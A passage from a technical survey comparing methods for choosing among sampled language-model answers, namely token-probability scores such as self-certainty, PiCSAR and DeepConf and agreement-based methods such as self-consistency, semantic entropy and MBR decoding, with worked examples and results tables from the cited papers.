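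Beam search has a related problem with current models. Its more probable outputs can beat sampled ones when there are only a few, but extra ones add little. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested it on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, taking a majority vote among the outputs for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With two outputs, beam search got 35.1% right, compared with 29.6% for sampling at temperature 0.6. With eight, beam search reached only 36.9%, while sampling reached 41.3%.

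### What self-certainty measures

Kang and colleagues based self-certainty on the idea that a model is least certain when it gives every token the same probability, 1/V. They measured how far its actual prediction is from this uniform distribution, U, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(U‖p) = Σⱼ (1/V) log((1/V) / p(j)) = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V p(j))

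Self-certainty is the average, over an answer's tokens, of the KL divergence KL(U ‖ p), where U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and p is the model's predicted distribution for that token. The divergence is 0 when the prediction is uniform and grows without limit as the probability of any token in the vocabulary approaches zero.

The divergence is not symmetric, and its direction has a large effect. The reverse, KL(p‖U), equals log V minus the entropy, so it would rank candidates exactly as negative entropy does. It weights each token by its probability, whereas KL(U‖p) weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

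A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the difference:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.62 | 2.46 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

The leading token has the same probability in the first two rows, but self-certainty is almost six times as high in the second because two of the other tokens are very unlikely. In the third row, the two leading tokens have similar probabilities, yet self-certainty is still higher than in the last row, where the leading token has a probability of 97%. Entropy ranks the last row as more certain than the third.

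Real vocabularies are so large that unlikely tokens dominate the score. With 100,000 tokens, the ten most probable ones together have a ten-thousandth of the weight. They do still affect the score indirectly, as the model's logits show. Logits are the raw numbers z(j) that a model computes for each token and converts to probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Substituting them into the formula gives

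self-certainty at one position = log Σⱼ exp z(j) − (average logit) − log V

When one token dominates, the first term is almost equal to that token's logit, so self-certainty measures how far that logit is above the average logit. If a second token's logit rises to match it and the others stay the same, the first term rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and the average hardly moves, so the score increases slightly. Self-certainty is therefore a poor way to detect that probability is split between two candidates, such as two dates, although it is good at detecting that nearly all other tokens are very unlikely.

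Kang and colleagues also support the score with a theoretical argument, proving that a small training step towards a token raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability is greater than the sum of all the tokens' squared probabilities. In the first row of the table, that sum is 0.52, so a step towards the leading token, which has a probability of 0.7, would raise self-certainty, and a step towards any other token would lower it.

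This suggests that training tends to raise self-certainty when the desired token is already the most probable. A training step towards a wrong token that is already the most probable would also raise it, so this effect doesn't link self-certainty to truth.

### Picking a single answer by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues mostly tested the score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. They sampled up to 64 responses to each question at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling (p = 0.9), discarded those without a readable answer, and returned the highest-scoring one. The first comparison used LiveBench-Math, a set of maths problems published after the model's release.

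With 16 or more candidates, all the scores based on the whole vocabulary generally did better than perplexity, but only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64 candidates. The results for perplexity, entropy and the other scores levelled off or fell after 16. Kang and colleagues had already removed responses without an answer, so perplexity's tendency to select them can't explain its decline here. Perplexity might do even worse in a task where a program can't detect such responses.

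They then ran the method on GSM8K, on MATH, and on CRUXEval-O, where the model has to predict the output of a short Python program. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Candidates | First readable answer | Mean log-probability | Self-certainty | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
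| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 58.6 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 63.4 |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 50.4 |

With eight candidates, self-certainty beat mean log-probability by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The gap was wider with the larger sets on the maths tests, reaching 4.7 points on MATH. So the choice between these two scores matters little when sampling five or ten answers, but more when sampling dozens.

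Self-consistency, which returns the most frequent answer, did better than self-certainty in every row. But it only works if equivalent answers can be matched automatically. Two programs can solve the same problem with completely different code, so there may be no most frequent answer. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs, self-certainty raised Llama's score from 18.1% for a single sample to 21.2% with eight candidates and 21.9% with 64. The score for Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model for writing code, rose from 52.1% to 54.7% with eight candidates and 55.4% with 64.

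The two kinds of score can differ, as in one worked example where the model has to solve x² − 12x + 16 = 0. One response wrongly factors the left side as (x − 4)(x − 4), and another correctly applies the quadratic formula. The wrong response has a slightly better perplexity (1.18 against 1.21), but the correct one has higher self-certainty (17.02 against 14.49). Kang and colleagues suggest that an early mistake lowers self-certainty in later steps, even when those steps are correct, though a single example can only illustrate this.

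The self-certainty experiments test reasoning, not factual hallucination. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem from the question, and a mistake may make its next steps less predictable. A wrong birthplace often takes only one or two tokens, with no reasoning before it, which leaves very little text from which to calculate self-certainty. The results may also hold for factual questions, but these experiments don't show that.

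### PiCSAR and a second test of self-certainty

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) returned to total log-probability in *PiCSAR*. Their score adds a term for the reasoning to a term for the final answer:

log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x)

Here x is the question, r is the reasoning, y is the answer, and a is an added instruction to give the final answer. The program gets the first term when the model generates the reasoning. For the second, it adds the instruction after the reasoning and measures how probable the answer is next. Without the instruction, the model might give the answer a low probability only because it was likely to write something else first.

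The first term is a sum, so it favours short reasoning. Suppose one candidate's reasoning has 100 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.20, and another's has 150 with a mean of −0.15. The totals are −20 and −22.5, so the shorter one leads by 2.5. If the model gives their answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the second term reduces that lead by only about 0.6. The second term decides the ranking only when the reasoning totals are close, as Leang and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried dividing the first term by the length of the reasoning and got similar results.

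They examined how the two terms relate to correctness by splitting Llama-3.1-8B's responses to MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, at the median of each term:

| Reasoning term | Answer term | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 71.7% |
| High | Low | 62.2% |
| Low | High | 39.0% |
| Low | Low | 31.6% |

The reasoning term matters far more. But these figures pool responses to different problems, and easy problems tend to need less reasoning, which raises the total. Some of the difference between 62.2% and 39.0% is therefore probably due to problem difficulty.

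The selection tests avoid this, since they compare candidates for the same problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Candidates | Self-certainty | PiCSAR | At least one candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 72.8 |
| MATH-500 | 32 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 82.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 6 | 26.5 | 29.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 92.8 |

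GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. With four options per question, 32 guesses will usually include the right answer, so the last GPQA-Diamond column overstates the model's ability. The MATH-500 figures are more informative. With 32 candidates, the model produced a correct answer to 82.2% of the problems, but PiCSAR chose a correct one for only 53.9%, missing most of the potential gain from sampling.

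PiCSAR did better than self-certainty on both tests with all five ordinary language models that Leang and colleagues tried. Self-certainty gained almost nothing from the additional candidates, whereas its main advantage in Kang and colleagues' experiments with the same Llama model was steady improvement as candidates were added. On MATH-500, self-certainty improved substantially only with Qwen3-32B, from 71.9% to 75.7%. That gain is doubtful because the model's average scores with six candidates match those of the smaller Qwen3-8B to two decimal places on three of the tests, which looks like a copying error.

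The two groups' results might differ because they used different sampling temperatures or prompts. Until the cause is known, it would be unwise to count on self-certainty improving with more samples.

### Scoring part of an answer

An average over a long answer can hide a short passage in which the model was unsure. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Think with Confidence*, a method they call DeepConf. At each position it computes

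C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j), summed over the k most probable tokens

As with self-certainty, the result is high when the alternatives to the leading token are very unlikely. It doesn't depend on which token the program drew. DeepConf then combines these values over part of the answer in one of three ways:

- Lowest group confidence takes the average over each overlapping window of, say, 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest.
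- Bottom 10% group confidence averages the lowest tenth of the windows.
- Tail confidence averages the last 2,048 tokens, which usually include the conclusion.

Suppose each token in a 10,000-token solution has a value of 15, except for 500 tokens in an uncertain passage, which each have a value of 10. The average over the whole solution is 14.75, only 0.25 lower than it would be without the passage. The average over a 2,048-token window that includes the whole passage is about 13.8, a drop nearly five times as large.

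Fu and colleagues compared the distributions of these scores for correct and incorrect solutions to 30 competition problems, with 4,096 solutions per problem. The bottom 10% and tail scores separated the two groups better than the overall average did. This comparison also pools solutions to different problems. Their accuracy results come from votes weighted by certainty, not from choosing the single top-ranked answer, so they don't show how well the scores would work in CRR.

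A program can compute lowest group confidence while the model is still writing, which it cannot do with scores for complete answers. DeepConf stops a solution as soon as the average confidence in the latest window falls below a threshold. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens with DeepConf than with an ordinary majority vote among 512 complete solutions. Accuracy was 97.9% with DeepConf and 97.1% with the majority vote.

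The scores depend on settings that have no obvious right value, such as k, the number of tokens in the sum. In the four-token table above, with k = 2, C is 1.33 for the first row and 0.78 for the second, which scores lower because it has a strong runner-up. With k = 4, the values are 1.82 and 3.85, so the order reverses. DeepConf originally used k = 20, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which used k = 5 to save memory.

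The length of the window also matters. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that how well the bottom 10% score tells right solutions from wrong ones depends strongly on how the program divides the text. Even at its best setting, the score did worse than NeuralConf, the method the paper proposes.

Li and colleagues tested both self-certainty and DeepConf on their half-billion-parameter Qwen model. With eight samples per GSM8K problem, an ordinary vote at temperature 1 got 31.6% right, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. An ordinary vote at temperature 0.6 got 41.3%. Li and colleagues seem to have run both certainty methods at temperature 1 too. If so, lowering the temperature improved accuracy about five times as much as DeepConf did.

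### Reasoning or fluent wording

In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) questioned whether these scores reflect the quality of reasoning at all. Hiding the earlier steps should make a score much worse at choosing answers if it depends on each step following from the one before, but should make little difference if it mostly reflects how natural each sentence is.

They sampled ten responses to each question from three small models and ranked them by self-certainty, mean log-probability and entropy. Then they recomputed the scores after disrupting the responses in several ways:

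- They blocked attention between steps, so that the model scored each sentence knowing the question but not the preceding sentences. In a stronger version, they hid the question too.
- They shuffled the sentences into a random order.
- They had a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, compute the probabilities.

None of this changed the answers themselves, only which one the program picked. The main tables give these percentages of correct picks. The averages cover five tests of maths, science and logic:

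| Model and test | Undisturbed | Steps hidden | Steps and question hidden | Shuffled | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0 | 45.5 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 51.8 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 32.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 28.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, average | 32.4 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 30.7 |

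Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly capture fluent wording, because accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, but their tables show larger losses. For example, hiding the steps raised Qwen's average by 0.75 points according to the text, but lowered it by 1.8 points according to the table. The small scorer changed it by 0.7 points according to the text, but the table shows a drop of 5.1. The second version of the paper seems to have new tables and the old text.

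The tables also conflict with one another. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is 36.4% in the main tables and about 96% in the appendix, and Llama's is 30.1% and about 89%. Kang and colleagues got 87% from the same Llama model, so the appendix is more believable, and the main tables may contain grading errors. The appendix figures imply that, with self-certainty, shuffling lowered the average by 0.3 points for Qwen, 2.3 for Llama and 1.3 for Phi. The small scorer lowered it by 4.1, 2.4 and 0.6 points.

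Whether such losses are small depends on how much ranking helped in the first place. In Kang and colleagues' tests, choosing among eight candidates by self-certainty scored 2.5 to 5.5 points higher than taking the first readable answer, so a loss of two points could be about half the gain. Kim and Kim don't consistently compare their results with a random choice among the candidates, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit remained.

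MATH-500 is a particularly weak test with Qwen. The model gets around 95% of the problems right, so most candidates are correct and almost any way of choosing among them will do well. Kim and Kim nevertheless used only this combination in two further experiments, one that paraphrased each sentence and one that cut off the end of the reasoning. Neither change made much difference, as one would expect from such a weak test.

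The tables do show that the scores keep much of their usefulness when the connections between steps are hidden from the model, so a good part of what they measure must lie within individual sentences. But the 6.5-point drop on GPQA-Diamond suggests that these connections also contribute, at least on hard questions.

Kim and Kim propose a "contrastive" score that is meant to isolate those connections. It takes the ordinary score and subtracts half of the score computed with the steps hidden. There is no good evidence yet that this helps. In the main text, average accuracy is 39.1% for the contrastive score and 38.7% for self-certainty. In the appendix, where the averages are higher, the contrastive score does slightly worse than self-certainty for all three models, with 83.0% against 83.4% for Qwen, 45.9% against 47.1% for Llama, and 44.8% against 45.2% for Phi.

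### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute all of these scores, but commercial providers restrict access to token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's API could return the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives at each position, but not for its reasoning models. Google offered a similar option for some Gemini models. Anthropic's API for Claude returned no token probabilities. These options vary by model, so developers have to check the documentation for the one they use.

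Total and mean log-probability need only the probabilities of the generated tokens, and DeepConf's formula with k = 20 needs only 20 alternatives for each token. Entropy needs the whole vocabulary, but 20 tokens usually give a good approximation because unlikely tokens add little to it. Self-certainty can't be approximated this way because almost all of its weight falls on tokens the interface leaves out. PiCSAR also needs the probabilities of the reasoning, which companies often hide.

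A developer without access to a commercial model's token probabilities could use an open-weight model to score the commercial model's answers. Kim and Kim's small scorer did essentially this and lost a few points of accuracy on average. But the score measures how predictable the answer is to the open-weight model, which may never have learned the relevant fact.

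## Scores built from agreement between answers

A score based on token probabilities treats every wording as a separate answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Counting the two wordings of Paris as one answer with a probability of 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

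Splitting an answer's probability across different wordings can also change which answer ranks first. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.3, "It's Paris" 0.25 and "Rome" 0.45, "Rome" would be the most probable wording, although Paris would be the more probable answer, at 0.55. Agreement scores avoid this by comparing what the samples mean. Most need only the text of the samples, not token probabilities.

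### Self-consistency

The simplest method counts matching final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model reason step by step several times, extracted the final answer from each sample and returned the most frequent one. If aᵢ is the final answer in sample i, the method returns the answer a that maximises

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

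where 1(·) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first distance and answered 40. Two samples reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer, while mistakes lead to different ones.

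The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the correct year had a probability of 0.5 and four wrong years shared the rest. If the program breaks ties at random, a vote returns the correct year 69% of the time with five samples and 83% with ten. If a wrong year had been the most probable, taking more samples would have made the vote more likely to return that year.

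Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question in their main experiments. For PaLM-540B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Greedy decoding | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that combine several facts) | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no factual questions) | 74.2 | 78.4 |
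| HotpotQA (factual questions that need several steps) | 28.9 | 33.8 |

BoolQ and HotpotQA come closest to testing hallucination because the model answered them without a source text, so they measure factual accuracy. Voting raised scores on them by 4 to 5 percentage points, compared with 18 on GSM8K. Repeated reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

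Wang and colleagues also tried returning the sample with the highest log-probability, much as P-CRR does. With a version of GPT-3, this improved accuracy far less than voting among the same number of samples did.

Self-consistency compares only final answers, which must be in a form that a program can match, so a vote can return a correct answer whose explanation contains false statements. In one example, PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Two samples correctly answered no, but Wang and colleagues note that the population figures in those samples were not exactly right.

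### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

Full-sentence answers rarely match word for word, so Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if an NLI model judges that each entails the other. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. They compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches.

A selection method can return a member of the largest group. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this for code in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. Their version runs the candidate programs and groups those with the same output. With GPT-3.5, it selected correct database queries for 45.6% of the questions in BIRD-SQL, compared with 41.9% for a random candidate. All members of a group get the same score, so choosing between them requires a second rule,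 such as mean log-probability.

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different, so answers that partly agree can split the vote. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups. If two of seven candidates answer "1998", two answer "1 October 1998" and three answer "1999", the largest group is 1999, even though four candidates agree on 1998.

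The NLI model also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the model classified equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. At the TriviaQA error rate, it would misclassify about three of the 45 pairs among ten candidates. One error can put an answer in the wrong group, but this changes the result only if the largest groups are close in size.

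### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues developed this grouping to compute semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread across different meanings:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups c

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Without token probabilities, a program can use the share of samples in each group instead. If seven of ten samples answer Paris, two Rome and one London, the semantic entropy is

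−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.2 log 0.2 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

All ten samples share the value of 0.80 because semantic entropy scores the question, not the individual answers. The value would be the same if seven samples had answered Rome and two Paris. To use semantic entropy for CRR, a program first has to choose a group, usually the largest, so the group's size determines the ranking. Semantic entropy is more useful for deciding whether to answer at all.

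Semantic entropy identifies questions that a model is likely to get wrong. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, and grouped them by meaning. On TriviaQA, the samples formed an average of 1.89 groups when the model's answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. The AUROC was 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for counting the groups. On CoQA, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

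Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. They designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

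### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding replaces groups with degrees of similarity. It comes from statistical decision theory, and researchers in machine translation used it long before chatbots existed. The program chooses the output with the lowest expected error, or equivalently the highest expected gain, if the other possible outputs are weighted by their probability. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, explain how to estimate the gain from samples. For N candidates, the program returns the candidate sᵢ that maximises

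(1/N) Σⱼ G(sⱼ, sᵢ), summed over j = 1, …, N

where the gain G measures how similar two candidates are.

If G is E, the probability that two candidates support one another in meaning, this becomes the agreement score divided by N, which gives the same ranking. S-CRR, which roughly halved GPT2-small's unfaithful replies on FaithDial, is therefore MBR decoding with an NLI model as the measure of similarity. Other choices of G give the simpler methods:

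| Gain G between two candidates | What the program returns |
|---|---|
| 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0 | The most frequent wording |
| 1 if the final answers match, otherwise 0 | The self-consistency answer |
| 1 if each entails the other, otherwise 0 | A member of the largest group |
| Probability of mutual support | The S-CRR choice |

The method in the third row assumes that the NLI model labels pairs of answers consistently. If it labels A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but A and C as different, the groups depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

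Partial credit solves the BSkyB problem. Let G be 1 for identical answers, 0.6 between "1998" and "1 October 1998", and 0 between either of these and "1999". Each of the four candidates that agree on 1998 then has a total of 2 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2, which is higher than the total of 3 for each "1999".

But partial credit can also reward vagueness. Suppose two candidates say that Elvis Presley was born in Mississippi, two say Memphis and one says "in the American South". If the vague answer has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the others, and Mississippi and Memphis have a similarity of 0.1, the vague answer scores 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Each Mississippi candidate scores 1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 2.8. A majority vote could not choose the vague answer, because only one candidate gave it.

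The choice of answer therefore depends heavily on how the program measures similarity. Bertsch and colleagues cite research on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality that is not very sensitive to differences in names and numbers. Translations chosen with COMET contained more errors in names and numbers. A measure with this weakness would be a poor choice for reducing hallucination, since a hallucination is often just a wrong name or date.

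The formula also allows the program to use one set of samples as candidates and a different set for comparison. Bertsch and colleagues recommend this when the sample is small. The comparison samples should represent everything the model might answer, while the candidates need only be good answers. A program could therefore draw the comparison samples at temperature 1 and the candidates at a lower temperature. Wan and colleagues used the same set for both.

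### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A program can compute one embedding per candidate and compare the embeddings with simple arithmetic, instead of running an NLI model on every pair.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, score a whole question by its radial dispersion, which is how far the embeddings of its sampled answers spread around their average. To select an answer, they also score each candidate by its own distance from the average and rank the closest first.

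This is almost the same as MBR decoding. If every embedding uᵢ has length 1 and ū is their average, then

‖uᵢ − ū‖² = 1 − 2 uᵢ · ū + ‖ū‖²

The product uᵢ · ū is candidate i's average cosine similarity to all the candidates, and the other terms are the same for every candidate, so the one with the smallest distance has the highest average similarity. Nguyen and colleagues sum the absolute differences between coordinates instead of the squared differences, which can occasionally change the order. A weighted version shifts the average towards the more probable candidates.

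They tested selection among ten candidates with four open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the four models gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Mean log-probability | Self-consistency | Self-certainty | Distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 23.1 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.1 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
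| Arithmetic | 93.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 63.0 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Average | 60.7 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

The distance scores have the best averages only because of GPQA-Diamond. On the other three tests, they are within about half a point of self-consistency. The models answered GPQA-Diamond in free text, where exact matches are rare, so self-consistency had few matching answers to count. Grouping answers by meaning would have made the comparison fairer.

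Nguyen and colleagues also counted a GPQA-Diamond answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.3. Word-overlap measures have exaggerated progress in other work on hallucination. One of the self-certainty figures is also doubtful, because the result for Falcon3 on GPQA-Diamond is 22.8% in one table and 27.5% in another. The higher figure would raise self-certainty's overall average to 62.1%.

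Embeddings can also replace the NLI model in grouping answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) attaches the question to each answer, computes embeddings and groups those that are close together. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's grouping with those produced by a language model, an NLI model and embeddings. All three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement with the person, where 1 is a perfect match, and none was consistently best.

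### Universal self-consistency

The most general method is universal self-consistency, in which Chen and colleagues put all the candidates into one prompt and ask a language model to select the most consistent one. It needs no rule for extracting answers and can recognise partial agreement. In one example, no two candidates gave the same list, and the model picked the list whose items appeared most often in the others.

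They usually sampled eight candidates. The percentages of correct answers on the maths tests, and of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, were:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Random candidate | Self-consistency | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 73.4 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
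| GPT-3.5, MATH | 33.2 | 26.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| PaLM 2-L, TruthfulQA | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 79.8 | 80.6 | – | 82.5 |

On maths problems, the answers the model chose were about as accurate as those chosen by an exact vote count. Ordinary voting doesn't work on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, because the answers are free-form. There, letting the model choose raised PaLM 2-L's score by almost 5 points over picking a candidate at random. GPT-3.5 gained 1.9 points, which is small enough to be chance. A trained classifier graded the answers, and such classifiers agreed with people on 90% to 95% of validation examples.

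A model that compares candidates in a prompt can miscount them or lose track of a long list. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 candidates instead of eight, whereas an exact count can only become more precise with more samples. The order of the candidates mattered little. PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K averaged 89.7% over five random orders, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

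The model may also choose without comparing the candidates properly. In examples from Kang and colleagues, it worked through the responses to a maths problem one by one, but for a coding problem it picked a response with no explanation.

Chen and colleagues also tested summaries of long government reports. A random candidate scored 38.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Asking for the most consistent summary raised the score to 40.2, and asking for the most detailed one raised it to 42.4. But word overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, and a more detailed summary has more room for unsupported statements.

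Two later methods try to avoid the extra call to the language model. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) train special tokens whose embeddings summarise each response, then choose the response most similar to the rest. This adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) applies MBR decoding to legal and compliance work at Meta. Its similarity measure typically gives 60% of the weight to embeddings and 40% to word overlap, because small differences in wording can matter in a contract. The paper reports that MBR decoding with this measure did significantly better than universal self-consistency.

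### Long answers

All these methods return one whole candidate, so if every candidate mixes true and false claims, the returned answer will include false ones. Entailment between whole answers is also less useful when answers contain many claims. Two biographies of the same person, for example, will almost always include different details, so neither entails the other, and every candidate may end up in its own group.

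Farquhar and colleagues therefore scored claims separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and labelled 150 claims from them as true or false. Simply generating each sentence again would not have worked, because one sample might describe the person's family and the next their career. Instead, the procedure for each claim was:

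1. A language model writes questions to which the claim could be the answer.
2. GPT-4 answers each question three more times.
3. The program computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the questions.

This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues used the scores only for detection and did not build a new answer from the claims that passed.

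Building one could, in principle, produce something better than any candidate. Suppose three biographies each contain three true claims and one false one:

| Candidate | True claims | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | X |
| Second | A, B, D | Y |
| Third | A, C, D | Z |

A quarter of the claims will be false whichever candidate the program returns. Keeping only the claims that appear in at least two candidates leaves A, B, C and D, which are all true. Pass@N does not limit this method, because the answer built from those claims does not have to be one of the candidates.

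The example favours this rule because every true claim appears at least twice and no false one does. With real answers, the rule would keep any repeated error and drop true details that only one sample mentions, so the result could be accurate but bland. Combining the claims also requires another round of writing. Fang and colleagues warn that a model asked to merge several responses can confuse conflicting details and introduce new hallucinations, which is one reason they return an existing candidate. Deleting poorly supported claims from one candidate would involve less rewriting, but it couldn't add true claims that the candidate lacks.

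### What agreement costs

The main cost is generating N answers instead of one. The comparisons cost extra:

| Method | Additional work for N candidates | With N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Extracting and matching final answers | Negligible |
| Grouping by entailment | Up to N(N − 1) NLI calls | Up to 90 calls |
| Agreement score | N(N − 1) NLI calls | 90 calls |
| Embedding distance | N embeddings | 10 embeddings |
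| Universal self-consistency | One call to the language model | One long prompt |

The NLI figures include two calls per pair, one in each direction. An agreement score needs every pair, but grouping usually needs fewer calls because the program compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If ten answers form two groups, grouping needs at most 17 comparisons, or 34 calls.

Kuhn and colleagues consider this added computation small, since their NLI model was much smaller than the model that generated the answers. But Bouchard and Chauhan advise against NLI-based scores when users need a fast response. Scoring claims separately takes far more computation. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim would need 42 additional answers, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

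### Why the gain from more samples shrinks

Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which usually capture most of the benefit of voting. Bouchard and Chauhan found a similar pattern in detecting errors. They compared each original answer with 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 other samples, using four models and six sets of questions. In most of the 24 combinations of model and question set, each additional sample helped less than the one before. For GPT-4o on a set of common-sense questions, the AUROCs of their agreement scores rose from 0.54–0.57 with one comparison to 0.75–0.80 with 15.

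More samples didn't help when they were nearly all the same. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its original answer 99% of the time on the common-sense questions and almost always on a set of science questions. The AUROCs on both sets were between 0.46 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

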